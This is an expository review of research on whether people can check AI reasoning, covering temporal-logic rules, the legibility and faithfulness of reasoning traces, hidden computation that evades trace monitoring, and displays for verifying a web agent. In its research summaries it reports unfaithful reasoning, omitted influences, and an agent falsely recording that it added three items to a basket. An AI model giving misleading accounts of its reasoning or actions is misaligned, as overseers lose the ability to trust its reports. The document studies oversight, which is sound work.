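Besch and colleagues let the person and the robot correct each other, whereas earlier work usually assumed that one of them was right. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea with a design that starts a conversation when the person interrupts or does something the robot did not predict. A language model then identifies which of them lacks a fact. If it is the person, the robot states the fact and asks her to restate it, which is grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense. The researchers propose to test the design with people planning a dinner party, but report no results.

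### Precise rules that people misread

Engineers could give the operator the exact rules the robot follows instead of guessing what she believes. Signal temporal logic is one language for such rules. Its formulas state what must be true at every moment, or at some moment, within a given period. Researchers often describe these formulas as easy for people to interpret. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that made claims of this kind and found that none had tested them on anyone but its own authors.

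They then ran their own test with 62 people, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants saw a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team, and decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they said whether this was because no plan could obey the rules or because some permitted plan would lose.

An invented rule for a similar game shows why this is hard: "Stay at least two squares from every red player for the first 10 moves, and reach the flag within 30." People can easily think of a route that obeys this rule and wins, but a robot that runs into a red player on move 11 has also obeyed it.

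The participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. They did much better on valid rules than on invalid ones, and were usually wrong when the rules permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The team saw a similar bias when it reanalysed data from students and researchers trained in a related logic.

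Each participant saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. People preferred the English, but the format didn't significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. Training didn't solve the problem either. The 13 participants who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such rules, tended to score somewhat higher, but they were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. An engineer's assurance that she has read a specification and found it safe is therefore weak evidence of its safety.

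In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether drawing routes would help people check rules. The 55 participants judged whether a set of rules was valid or invalid, so guessing would have been right half the time. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". One of these groups also had software that checked whether each route obeyed the rules. The group without the software scored 66%, the group with it scored 67%, and people who drew nothing scored 62%. The differences were not significant, even though drawing roughly doubled the time people spent.

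One reason may be that drawing three winning routes can't show that rules are valid, because invalid rules can permit winning routes too. When the rules were invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to follow them, but had not found the case in which following them led to a loss.

Most participants in both studies were members of the public playing an unfamiliar game. Operators who know their own plant might do better, or they might do worse because real specifications are usually longer. One of Hurley and colleagues' participants described a more promising method of imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and checking whether the rules would prevent it. The researchers suggest training people to look for failures that the rules allow, or having software generate them. For "hold here", the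 software might show the operator a drone that stays still while the mast swings towards it.

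## How readable and truthful written AI reasoning is

People misread formal rules even when the rules are translated into English. A reasoning trace in ordinary sentences is an alternative, but it helps an operator follow a machine only if she can read it and it matches how the model reached its answer. The usual way of training reasoning models doesn't guarantee either condition.

### What the reward leaves out

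Companies train these models largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a trace and then an answer to a problem with a known solution, and a program checks the answer. Training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. If x is the problem and y* the correct answer, the expected reward is

R = Σ π(z | x) × π(y* | x, z)

The sum runs over every trace z that the model might write. The first factor is the probability that the model writes z, the second is the probability that it then gives the correct answer, and the formula includes nothing else about the trace.

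In an invented example, a model has to work out how far an inspection drone should stay from a mast. One trace reads "The mast can swing 6 metres and the drone needs 2 metres of clearance, so it should stay 8 metres away." Another reads "swing6 clr2 marinade 8". Both lead to the right answer and receive a reward of 1. Because training reinforces the whole successful trace, it also makes "marinade" slightly more likely next time, even though the word contributed nothing to the answer.

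Indirect pressures still tend to keep traces close to English. The model learned to reason from human text, and many changes of wording would make its reasoning worse. Developers can also reward readable language directly. Sullivan and Koller (2026) report in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, produced traces that were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. When DeepSeek penalized the switching, the traces became more readable but the model's performance fell.

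### A study of 14 models and its rerun

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) measured how common unreadable traces are. He gave 14 models, ten of them reasoning models, graduate-level science questions with the multiple-choice options removed. GPT-4o graded the traces for legibility, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. Ordinary prose scored 1, condensed notes about 3, and text above 5 was difficult to follow. One of DeepSeek-R1's traces included the phrase "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" in the middle of a chemistry problem.

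R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often produced illegible reasoning, then wrote the final answer in coherent prose. The six Claude models were much more legible. DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, almost never produced illegible text, which suggests that reinforcement learning caused the problem. Reasoning also became less legible towards the end of a trace and on harder questions.

To find out whether the illegible text was useful, Jose cut QwQ's traces at the point where they became hard to read and made the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. The cut also removed any readable reasoning after that point, so the loss of illegible text may not explain the whole drop. Cutting readable traces at the same points would have shown how much of the drop came from stopping early. In another test, Jose sampled 100 answers per question from QwQ and found almost no correlation (0.06) between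 the legibility of a trace and whether its answer was right.

R1's weights are public, so many companies host it. Jose used one of these providers. Someone later reran his code for R1 with another provider, using the same 100 questions and grader.

| | Jose's provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| **Average illegibility score** | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| **Traces scoring 7 or more** | 20% | 0% |
| **Answers graded correct** | 37% | 41% |
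| **Answers graded incorrect** | 40% | 29% |

The second provider's copy of R1 was more readable and more accurate. The gap was widest on the questions where the original traces had been worst, with 78% of answers wrong under the first provider and 48% under the second. The first provider was probably running R1 badly, but nobody could check this against DeepSeek's own service, which no longer offered the model. Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

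His figures for R1 should therefore be set aside. He thinks the QwQ results depend less on the provider but isn't confident of that. DeepSeek's own report on R1-Zero doesn't depend on an outside provider, and neither do the odd words in traces from OpenAI's o3, such as "vantage", "marinade" and "watchers". Unreadable reasoning does occur, but the study is no longer good evidence that it is common. The rerun also matters to anyone who runs an open model, because a hosting fault can apparently turn a trace into gibberish.

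### Private code, old habit or noise

Jose considered three explanations for illegible text. The model may have developed a private code that carries useful information. It may have kept a habit that training happened to reinforce, like "marinade" in the drone example. Or the text may be noise from unstable training.

QwQ's less readable traces did not produce more right answers, as they should have if the text were a code that worked better than English. Jose has pointed out that a code could still be useful without being better than English. But we would also expect a code to save space. DeepSeek penalizes its V3.2 model for long traces, and in long logic puzzles the model starts to abbreviate, writing "Dg" for "dog", for example. This saves nothing, because the model processes "dog" as one unit and "Dg" as two. One abbreviated passage took 92 units and would have taken 89 with the words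 in full. The model seems to be imitating people's hurried notes. Its traces also contain occasional Chinese phrases with a wrong character that sounds like the right one, a mistake people make when typing Chinese by sound.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes attempts to produce illegible reasoning. The researchers trained small models on mathematics problems with a high sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. One model learned to scatter fragments of computer code and foreign scripts through its reasoning, while its accuracy held steady or rose. The sums between the fragments remained in plain English, so the model had apparently learned to ignore the junk.

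The researchers also tried to force models to reason in a compressed code by rewarding very short traces. After long training with a budget of 50 units, one model mostly stopped reasoning and wrote filler instead. When asked how many metres one runner beat another by, it wrote "The result is 14 meters" twice and answered 14, but the correct answer was 56.

These experiments favour noise as the explanation, but the high temperature was unrealistic and the models were tiny. Habit better explains why o3 kept using the same odd words. Some of those words had also acquired a meaning. For example, "watchers" seems to refer to the people or systems checking the model's work. This semantic mismatch is harder to notice than gibberish because the sentence still reads as English. Developers have the same problem with the jargon of coding agents. The case that models use a powerful private code is weak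 so far, but most of the evidence comes from open models, because companies with closed models usually publish only summaries of the reasoning traces.

### A definition of drift

Sullivan and Koller ask whether this training must eventually pull a model away from human language. They define language drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

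LD(π) = average over prompts of Σ P(z, y | x) × ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

P is the probability that a person would write trace z and answer y, and π is the probability that the model would. The drift is 0 if the two probabilities are always equal, and large if the model almost never writes something that people often write.

They prove three theorems:

- Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer sets no upper limit on drift. The trace can move as far from human language as it likes without lowering the reward.
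- Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples, does set a limit, because the examples stay fixed and the model has to stay near them.
- For any cap on drift, there is a higher cap that allows a higher maximum reward.

The first theorem is about what can happen. Sullivan and Koller say that reinforcement training does not in itself cause drift, and that a particular fine-tuned model could drift further than a particular reinforcement-trained one.

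They take the third theorem to suggest that developers can't make traces easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest tasks. That goes well beyond what it proves. The definition covers answers as well as traces, so a model drifts when it gives different answers from people, whatever language it uses. Suppose that people get a type of problem right 80% of the time. A model writes exactly the kinds of solution that people write, but produces the right ones more often. If q is its share of right answers, its drift is

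0.8 × ln(0.8 / q) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / (1 − q))

| Model's share of right answers | Drift |
|---|---|
| **80%** | 0 |
| **90%** | 0.04 |
| **99%** | 0.43 |
| **99.9%** | 0.88 |
| **99.99%** | 1.34 |

The drift grows without limit as the errors disappear, as the theorem requires, yet a person could read every trace. A model that writes like a person half the time and produces pure gibberish the other half has a drift of only ln 2, or about 0.69, which is less than that of the readable model with 99.9% accuracy. This is because the formula measures how improbable human writing is for the model, not how strange the model's writing is to people.

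Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. On a problem that people nearly always get wrong, human traces lead to wrong answers, so a model that kept those traces but gave right answers would be using the words in some new sense. That is a fair point about a model that keeps the same traces, but the model could also write a new and correct argument in plain English, as a mathematician does when she solves an open problem.

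They also acknowledge that they haven't established how much drift a practical gain requires. In the table, going from 80% to 90% requires almost no drift. The theorem is compatible both with better models writing gibberish and with their writing clearer English than people do.

### Drift in three small models

Sullivan and Koller's experiments are more informative about actual training. They trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on school mathematics, by reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning, with five runs of each. To estimate legibility, they gave other small models the first part of a reasoning trace without the question and had them predict its final answer. If readers can follow a trace, its answer should become easier to predict as they see more of it.

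For Llama and Gemma, reinforcement learning produced less legible traces than fine-tuning, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas the other two answered almost none correctly. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new ways of reasoning.

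The Llama and Gemma runs also diverged. Copies of the same model, trained on the same problems, had more trouble following one another's traces after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. If larger models do the same, an operator who gets used to one version's language may have to learn the next version's from scratch.

Testing three models on one set of problems can't establish the explanation, because Qwen differs from the others in more than its head start. After reinforcement learning, Llama answered 23% of the problems correctly and Gemma 12%, so many of their traces were probably confused as well as oddly worded. The experiments did not test the third theorem.

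### Whether a weaker model can continue the trace

The readers in that experiment only had to guess an answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weaker models could use a trace to solve the problem. They took about 84,000 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. A much weaker model tried to finish each problem from the first few steps of a trace, then from progressively longer portions. The researchers call its average accuracy over all these portions transfer utility. A trace that skips steps scores low because the weaker model can't fill the gaps.

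GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 models, at 81%, but came 11th for transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues report a modest negative correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer, and conclude that current training produces traces that suit strong models but not weak ones. Their ranking gives this conclusion less support. Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate model, came first for transfer, and DeepSeek-R1, the fourth, came third. The correlation between the models' ranks is only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

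In mathematics, a weak model was better at judging whether a trace was correct when the trace came from a model with high transfer utility. On science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that checking science depends on facts that the weak model doesn't know and that clear working doesn't supply.

Transfer utility is a doubtful substitute for testing traces on people, however, mainly because it favours long traces. OpenReasoning-32B came second and averaged 5,716 tokens (words or parts of words) per trace. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a person would need about 18 minutes to read one. Gemma-3-12B came seventh with 686 tokens, or about two minutes. A small model doesn't tire, so it benefits from repetition that would make an operator give up. It might also be able to use compressed text that people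 can't read. Roytburg and colleagues tested no people, and they acknowledge that legibility for people could differ.

### Training for readability

Earlier work at OpenAI is better evidence that a small model can stand in for a person, at least during training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics with a reward for correct answers only. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

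The researchers then trained the model, which they called the prover, against a much smaller verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. As the "helpful" prover it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and as the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

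The sneaky prover stops the helpful prover from winning by style alone. If the verifier accepted any neatly laid out solution, the sneaky prover would exploit that, and the next round would teach the verifier to look for something better than neatness. Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong one, however persuasive.

By the end, contractors judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as they had judged solutions from before the training, and the model solved many more problems than before. Training against a small verifier model had therefore made the solutions easier for people to check. Training was unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, measured in computing power, and it produced solutions that were hard to follow when the two were the same size.

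Training the prover to write readable solutions made it less accurate. It solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax and suggest that developers might avoid it by separating the model's reasoning from its proof of the answer.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, split the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check, and has to keep the same answer. On school mathematics, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game got 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may account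 for part of its poor result. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to read.

They call a translator "faithful" if its answer matches the solver's. This is much weaker than the usual meaning of faithfulness, because a translator could reach the same answer through an invented derivation that has nothing to do with what the solver did. Kirchner and colleagues likewise define legibility as whether a reader can check a solution, regardless of how the model found it.

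A readable trace may be all an operator needs for a mathematics problem, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was produced. It is not enough when she wants to know why a planner chose one route over another, or whether a model detected a warning before discounting it. A developer who rewards a model for readable traces could even make them less truthful, by teaching the model to write the reasons a reader would expect.

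### Fluent reasons for contradictory answers

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two ways a trace can be unfaithful. In post-hoc reasoning, the model settles on an answer first and then writes steps to justify it. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, caught some of this with ordinary questions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. They then asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. By the same reasoning the answer is yes, but the model argued that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful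 sense, and answered no again. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

Each trace looks reasonable on its own. An operator would normally ask only one of the questions, so she would have no reason to suspect that the model would have argued differently if she had reversed the question.

The researchers tested 15 models, plus one that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, on 4,834 such pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other, and if the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, at 0.04%, when it could reason at moderate length. When it could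 reason for much longer, its rate rose slightly, because it sometimes made up reasons for an answer where it had previously said it lacked the information.

The low rates are encouraging, but the test can detect unfaithful reasoning only when it leads to contradictory answers. A model that gets both versions right for reasons it doesn't state will pass. Arcuschin and colleagues also did not prove that the models decided first and reasoned afterwards. Reordering a question might change which facts a model recalls, and those facts might change its answer. The researchers consider this less likely, partly because they could detect some of the lean in the models' internal numbers before the reasoning began.

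Another approach is to introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava questioned whether omitting the hint makes a trace unfaithful, since the hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

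The two tests give very different impressions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which almost never contradicted itself on reversed questions but usually did not mention a hint it had used. Neither figure measures how truthful the model's reasoning is in general. An omission may be harmless when the stated steps support the answer, but it matters if the operator needs to know what influenced the model.

### Work that leaves no words

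The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, by late 2026, models could increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A model's written reasoning can therefore be accurate at every step and still leave out much of the reasoning behind its answer.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, isolated this effect in 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to answer arithmetic and code-reading questions immediately. In some trials the researchers first inserted filler, such as a fixed list of animal names or the counting numbers. The filler was the same for every question, so it could not contain reasoning about any particular one. Many models were still more accurate with the filler than without it, by up to 13 percentage points.

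Filler text gives a model more room to compute before it answers, but this may not fully explain why it helps. In one multiplication test, the filler still helped when the researchers blocked it from using any information from the question. Its benefit also varied widely with the model, the task and the choice of filler. The tasks were simple and artificial, and filler helped less than reasoning in words does.

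Ordinary traces may contain something similar. Baherwani and colleagues cite 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues, who could read a model's final answer from its internal activity long before the trace revealed it. In such cases, an operator may be reading steps towards a conclusion the model has already reached. In one of the open models Baherwani and colleagues examined, the internal activity during the filler also contained information about the right answer, so tools that examine this activity might detect work that no reader of the model's text could.

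## Experiments on people checking AI reasoning

Even a readable, truthful reasoning trace protects an operator only if she can use it to tell right answers from wrong ones. Experiments before 2025 gave little reason to expect that operators could do this. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice raised accuracy above what people or the AI achieved alone. Adding an explanation didn't raise accuracy further, but made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

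Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, before long reasoning traces were common. Researchers have since tested such traces directly on readers and found that some displays help people find errors, while others mainly make them more confident.

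### Traces that train models and traces people can follow

A trace can be useful to a model without suiting a reader. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of trace for questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time:

- DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning
- summaries of that reasoning in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o mini
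- explanations of the answer, also written by GPT-4o mini
- short traces that a program built from the relevant facts, so that they were correct by design

The researchers trained four small models on each kind of text and measured how many questions they then answered correctly. R1's own reasoning worked best for three of the four models. The program's traces did worse than the summaries and explanations for all four.

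People ranked the traces in almost the reverse order. The researchers showed five examples to each of 100 people, with 25 people seeing each kind of trace. When people rated how easily they could follow each step on a five-point scale, R1's reasoning scored 3.46, the explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. They also rated the mental demand of R1's reasoning at 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.31 for the program's traces.

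Length probably explains much of this, since R1 tends to write far more than the other sources. Participants also only rated the traces and did not have to find errors in them. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should write explanations for users separately from the traces that train models. Separate explanations would be easier for operators to read, but they can leave out mistakes that were visible in the traces. If Bansal and colleagues' finding carries over, an explanation would also make people accept the answer more readily.

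### Errors planted in the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice mistakes in a model's reasoning about moral questions. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture and a short text, a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. Some read reasoning with no deliberate errors. For the others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail found in neither the picture nor the text. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar ones.

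| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| **Missing step** | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| **Contradiction** | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| **Invented detail** | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Even the figure for missing steps is flattering, because some people report errors in reasoning that has none. If 15.5% of people would report an error in any trace, the share who really noticed the missing step was about

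(39.4 − 15.5) / (100 − 15.5) ≈ 28%

The same correction gives 63% for contradictions. A contradiction is visible in the text, but readers have to infer that a step is missing. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, which would not be a failure to notice it.

People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system nearly as much as people who read reasoning without errors. Those who reported an error gave trust ratings about a point lower. Across the experiment, agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82, and people who agreed more tended to report fewer errors.

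The correlation could arise because people trust a verdict they like and don't bother to check it, or equally because they find an error and then turn against the verdict. Park and colleagues say they have not shown that agreement reduces attention. Participants always answered the question about errors first, which may have affected the ratings that followed. People also tend to have an opinion on a moral question before they read any reasoning, whereas an operator who asks whether a pump will last the night may have none.

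Confident wording had a clearer effect. The researchers added words such as "definitely" to some traces and "perhaps" to others. People reported errors in 40.5% of the confident traces and 50.4% of the hedged ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages seem to include traces without errors, because the three flawed kinds alone would average about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have discouraged people from reporting errors, whether or not a trace contained any.

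An operator can't easily delegate the problem to a second model. Six models that checked the same reasoning caught 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the missing steps. When prompted to look specifically for missing steps, a model found 90% of them but also reported errors in half of the clean traces. Missing steps were also the most common error in models' untampered reasoning, though another model, GPT-5.2, classified the errors.

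### Formats that readers can step through

Rearranging the reasoning on the screen has produced better results. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a wrong unit or a miscounted quantity. Students marked each solution correct or incorrect and named the faulty step in those they marked incorrect.

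Each student used one of four formats. The first showed the whole solution as paragraphs of plain text. The second used the same text but revealed it one step at a time, next to a summary of the problem. The third showed the solution as lines of simplified computer code, with a panel tracking the value of each variable. The fourth showed it as a diagram, with quantities in boxes and arrows for the operations connecting them.

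| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain text** | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| **Text in steps** | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| **Code** | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| **Diagram** | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The accuracy scores are only limited evidence that the new formats helped. A student who marked every solution incorrect without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any group, so a format could have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. The improvement from 66.1% to 85.2% in identifying which of four to seven steps was wrong is better evidence, because suspicion alone wouldn't help with that task.

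The diagram itself may not explain the improvement. All three interactive formats placed the problem beside the solution, listed the problem's main numbers and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared, and the differences among them were not significant. Text broken into steps, with these aids, achieved more than half of the diagram's improvement in accuracy and about two-thirds of its improvement in finding the wrong step.

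These features make some errors easy to spot. One problem is to find the area of a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along one side and 20 along the other. If a step used eight-inch tiles, a student could see that the 8 matched nothing in the problem. If the reasoning were in a long paragraph, she would have to remember the original number or scroll back to find it.

The evidence on speed is weak. No interactive format was significantly faster than plain text. Zhou and colleagues report a significant overall difference in time, but they give exactly the same test result for time, accuracy and finding the wrong step, which is probably a copying error.

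### Maps of a long trace

Reasoning models write much longer traces than these worked solutions, and they often cover the same points several times. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built two displays that divide a DeepSeek-R1 trace into four stages: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and revising it, and giving the final answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorts the text into stages and summarizes each in a sentence.

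One display fills the screen with four coloured blocks. Clicking a block opens smaller stages, and clicking again shows the original words. The other display lays the same stages along a timeline, where the length of each section shows how many steps it took.

Eighteen people each used plain text and both displays, with a different problem each time. They described the model's strategy better with the displays, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1 for plain text. They also found the displays less work, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of them. Their estimates of how much of the trace the model had spent on checking were typically off by 14.6 percentage points with plain text and 0.3 with the displays. The smaller error is unsurprising because the displays showed the proportion.

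The displays did not help people judge whether the answer was right. Seventeen of the 18 judged correctly with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were too easy for a display to make much difference. In one, someone sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the reader has to check the total. Felder and colleagues showed that their displays help people describe what a model wrote, but not that they help people catch its mistakes.

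*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that is also meant to find mistakes in a reasoning trace. It splits the trace into sentences and identifies which earlier sentences each one depends on. It checks factual claims by searching the web. For logical steps, a language model translates the sentences into formulas, and a separate program tests whether the conclusion follows.

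The screen shows the sentences as a row of circles, with suspected errors in red. Red arcs connect each suspected error to later steps that rely on it. Below the row, summaries of each part of the trace appear next to the steps they cover. Clicking a suspected error shows the evidence against it.

Following these connections can reveal things that are hard to see in plain text. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 was answering a question about which New York Yankees baseball player had the most walks in 1977. The trace included a statistic marked as uncertain, but later used the number as if it had been confirmed. A participant discovered this by tracing the answer back through its premises. Someone reading the original text might have forgotten the earlier doubt by the time they reached the confident version.

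However, most of ReasonDiag's warnings are wrong. On 13 traces that people had checked sentence by sentence, it found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its warnings were correct. At those rates, traces with 100 real errors would produce about 260 warnings, about 180 of them false. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its warnings were correct. Chen and colleagues preferred to catch more errors because a reader can dismiss a false warning but would have to search the whole trace for an error the tool missed. That is reasonable if the reader has time to investigate each warning. Operators at Three Mile Island did not have time to investigate the more than 100 alarms they received in the first few minutes.

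Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study had no comparison group reading plain text, so it is unknown whether the tool helped them find more errors. One participant said that working out the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning, and several found the lines between steps confusing when there were many.

### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

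The traces discussed so far mostly explain answers to self-contained problems. An agent that browses the web also makes choices about where to look, when to stop and what to assume. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check such choices in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent. Magentic-UI shows its plan, a description of every action and summaries of groups of actions, next to screenshots of the pages it visited. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

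In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes.

Many of the mistakes were small and plausible. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, where residents pay less, and only two participants realized this. In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote in its record that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, although the basket contained only two.

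Participants did not always act on their doubts either. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted the result anyway. Another noticed that a recipe was missing but thought five out of six was good enough. The display contained much of the information people needed, but they found it long and repetitive, especially when they had been working on something else.

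The second study tested three ways of shortening the record. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants judged finished answers, two-thirds of which were wrong. Eight of the participants had also taken part in the first study.

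| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flowchart** | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| **Summary with links** | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| **Specification** | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Someone who called every answer wrong would have scored 67% overall, higher than the 57% with the flowchart and the 63% with the linked summary. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly, since the agent could visit the right website, look for the right price and still copy the wrong one.

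The specification drew attention to the answer instead, and people particularly liked the list of assumptions. But some felt lost without the order of events, and they went back to the full record more often than with the other displays. People did different tasks with each display, so easier tasks may account for some of the specification's lead.

### Faster and surer, but no better at catching errors

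For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record. Selecting a requirement or assumption now took the reader to the relevant text and highlighted the evidence on a screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant the result was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and average ratings that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

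| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers accepted** | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| **Wrong answers rejected** | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| **Average time when rejecting a wrong answer** | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| **Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7)** | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| **Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7)** | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of only two answers, both of them right answers that people no longer rejected. People correctly rejected 54% of wrong answers with each display. They were about 40 seconds faster when they caught an error.

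The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one. Their doubt could have prompted them to look again or ask a colleague. With the new display, people who accepted a wrong answer were slightly more confident than people who accepted a right one, so they no longer had that reason to check.

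The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers made the new display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. The tick meant "the agent reports that it did this", but a reader could easily take it to mean "this was done". The light at Three Mile Island had the same ambiguity, because it showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close.

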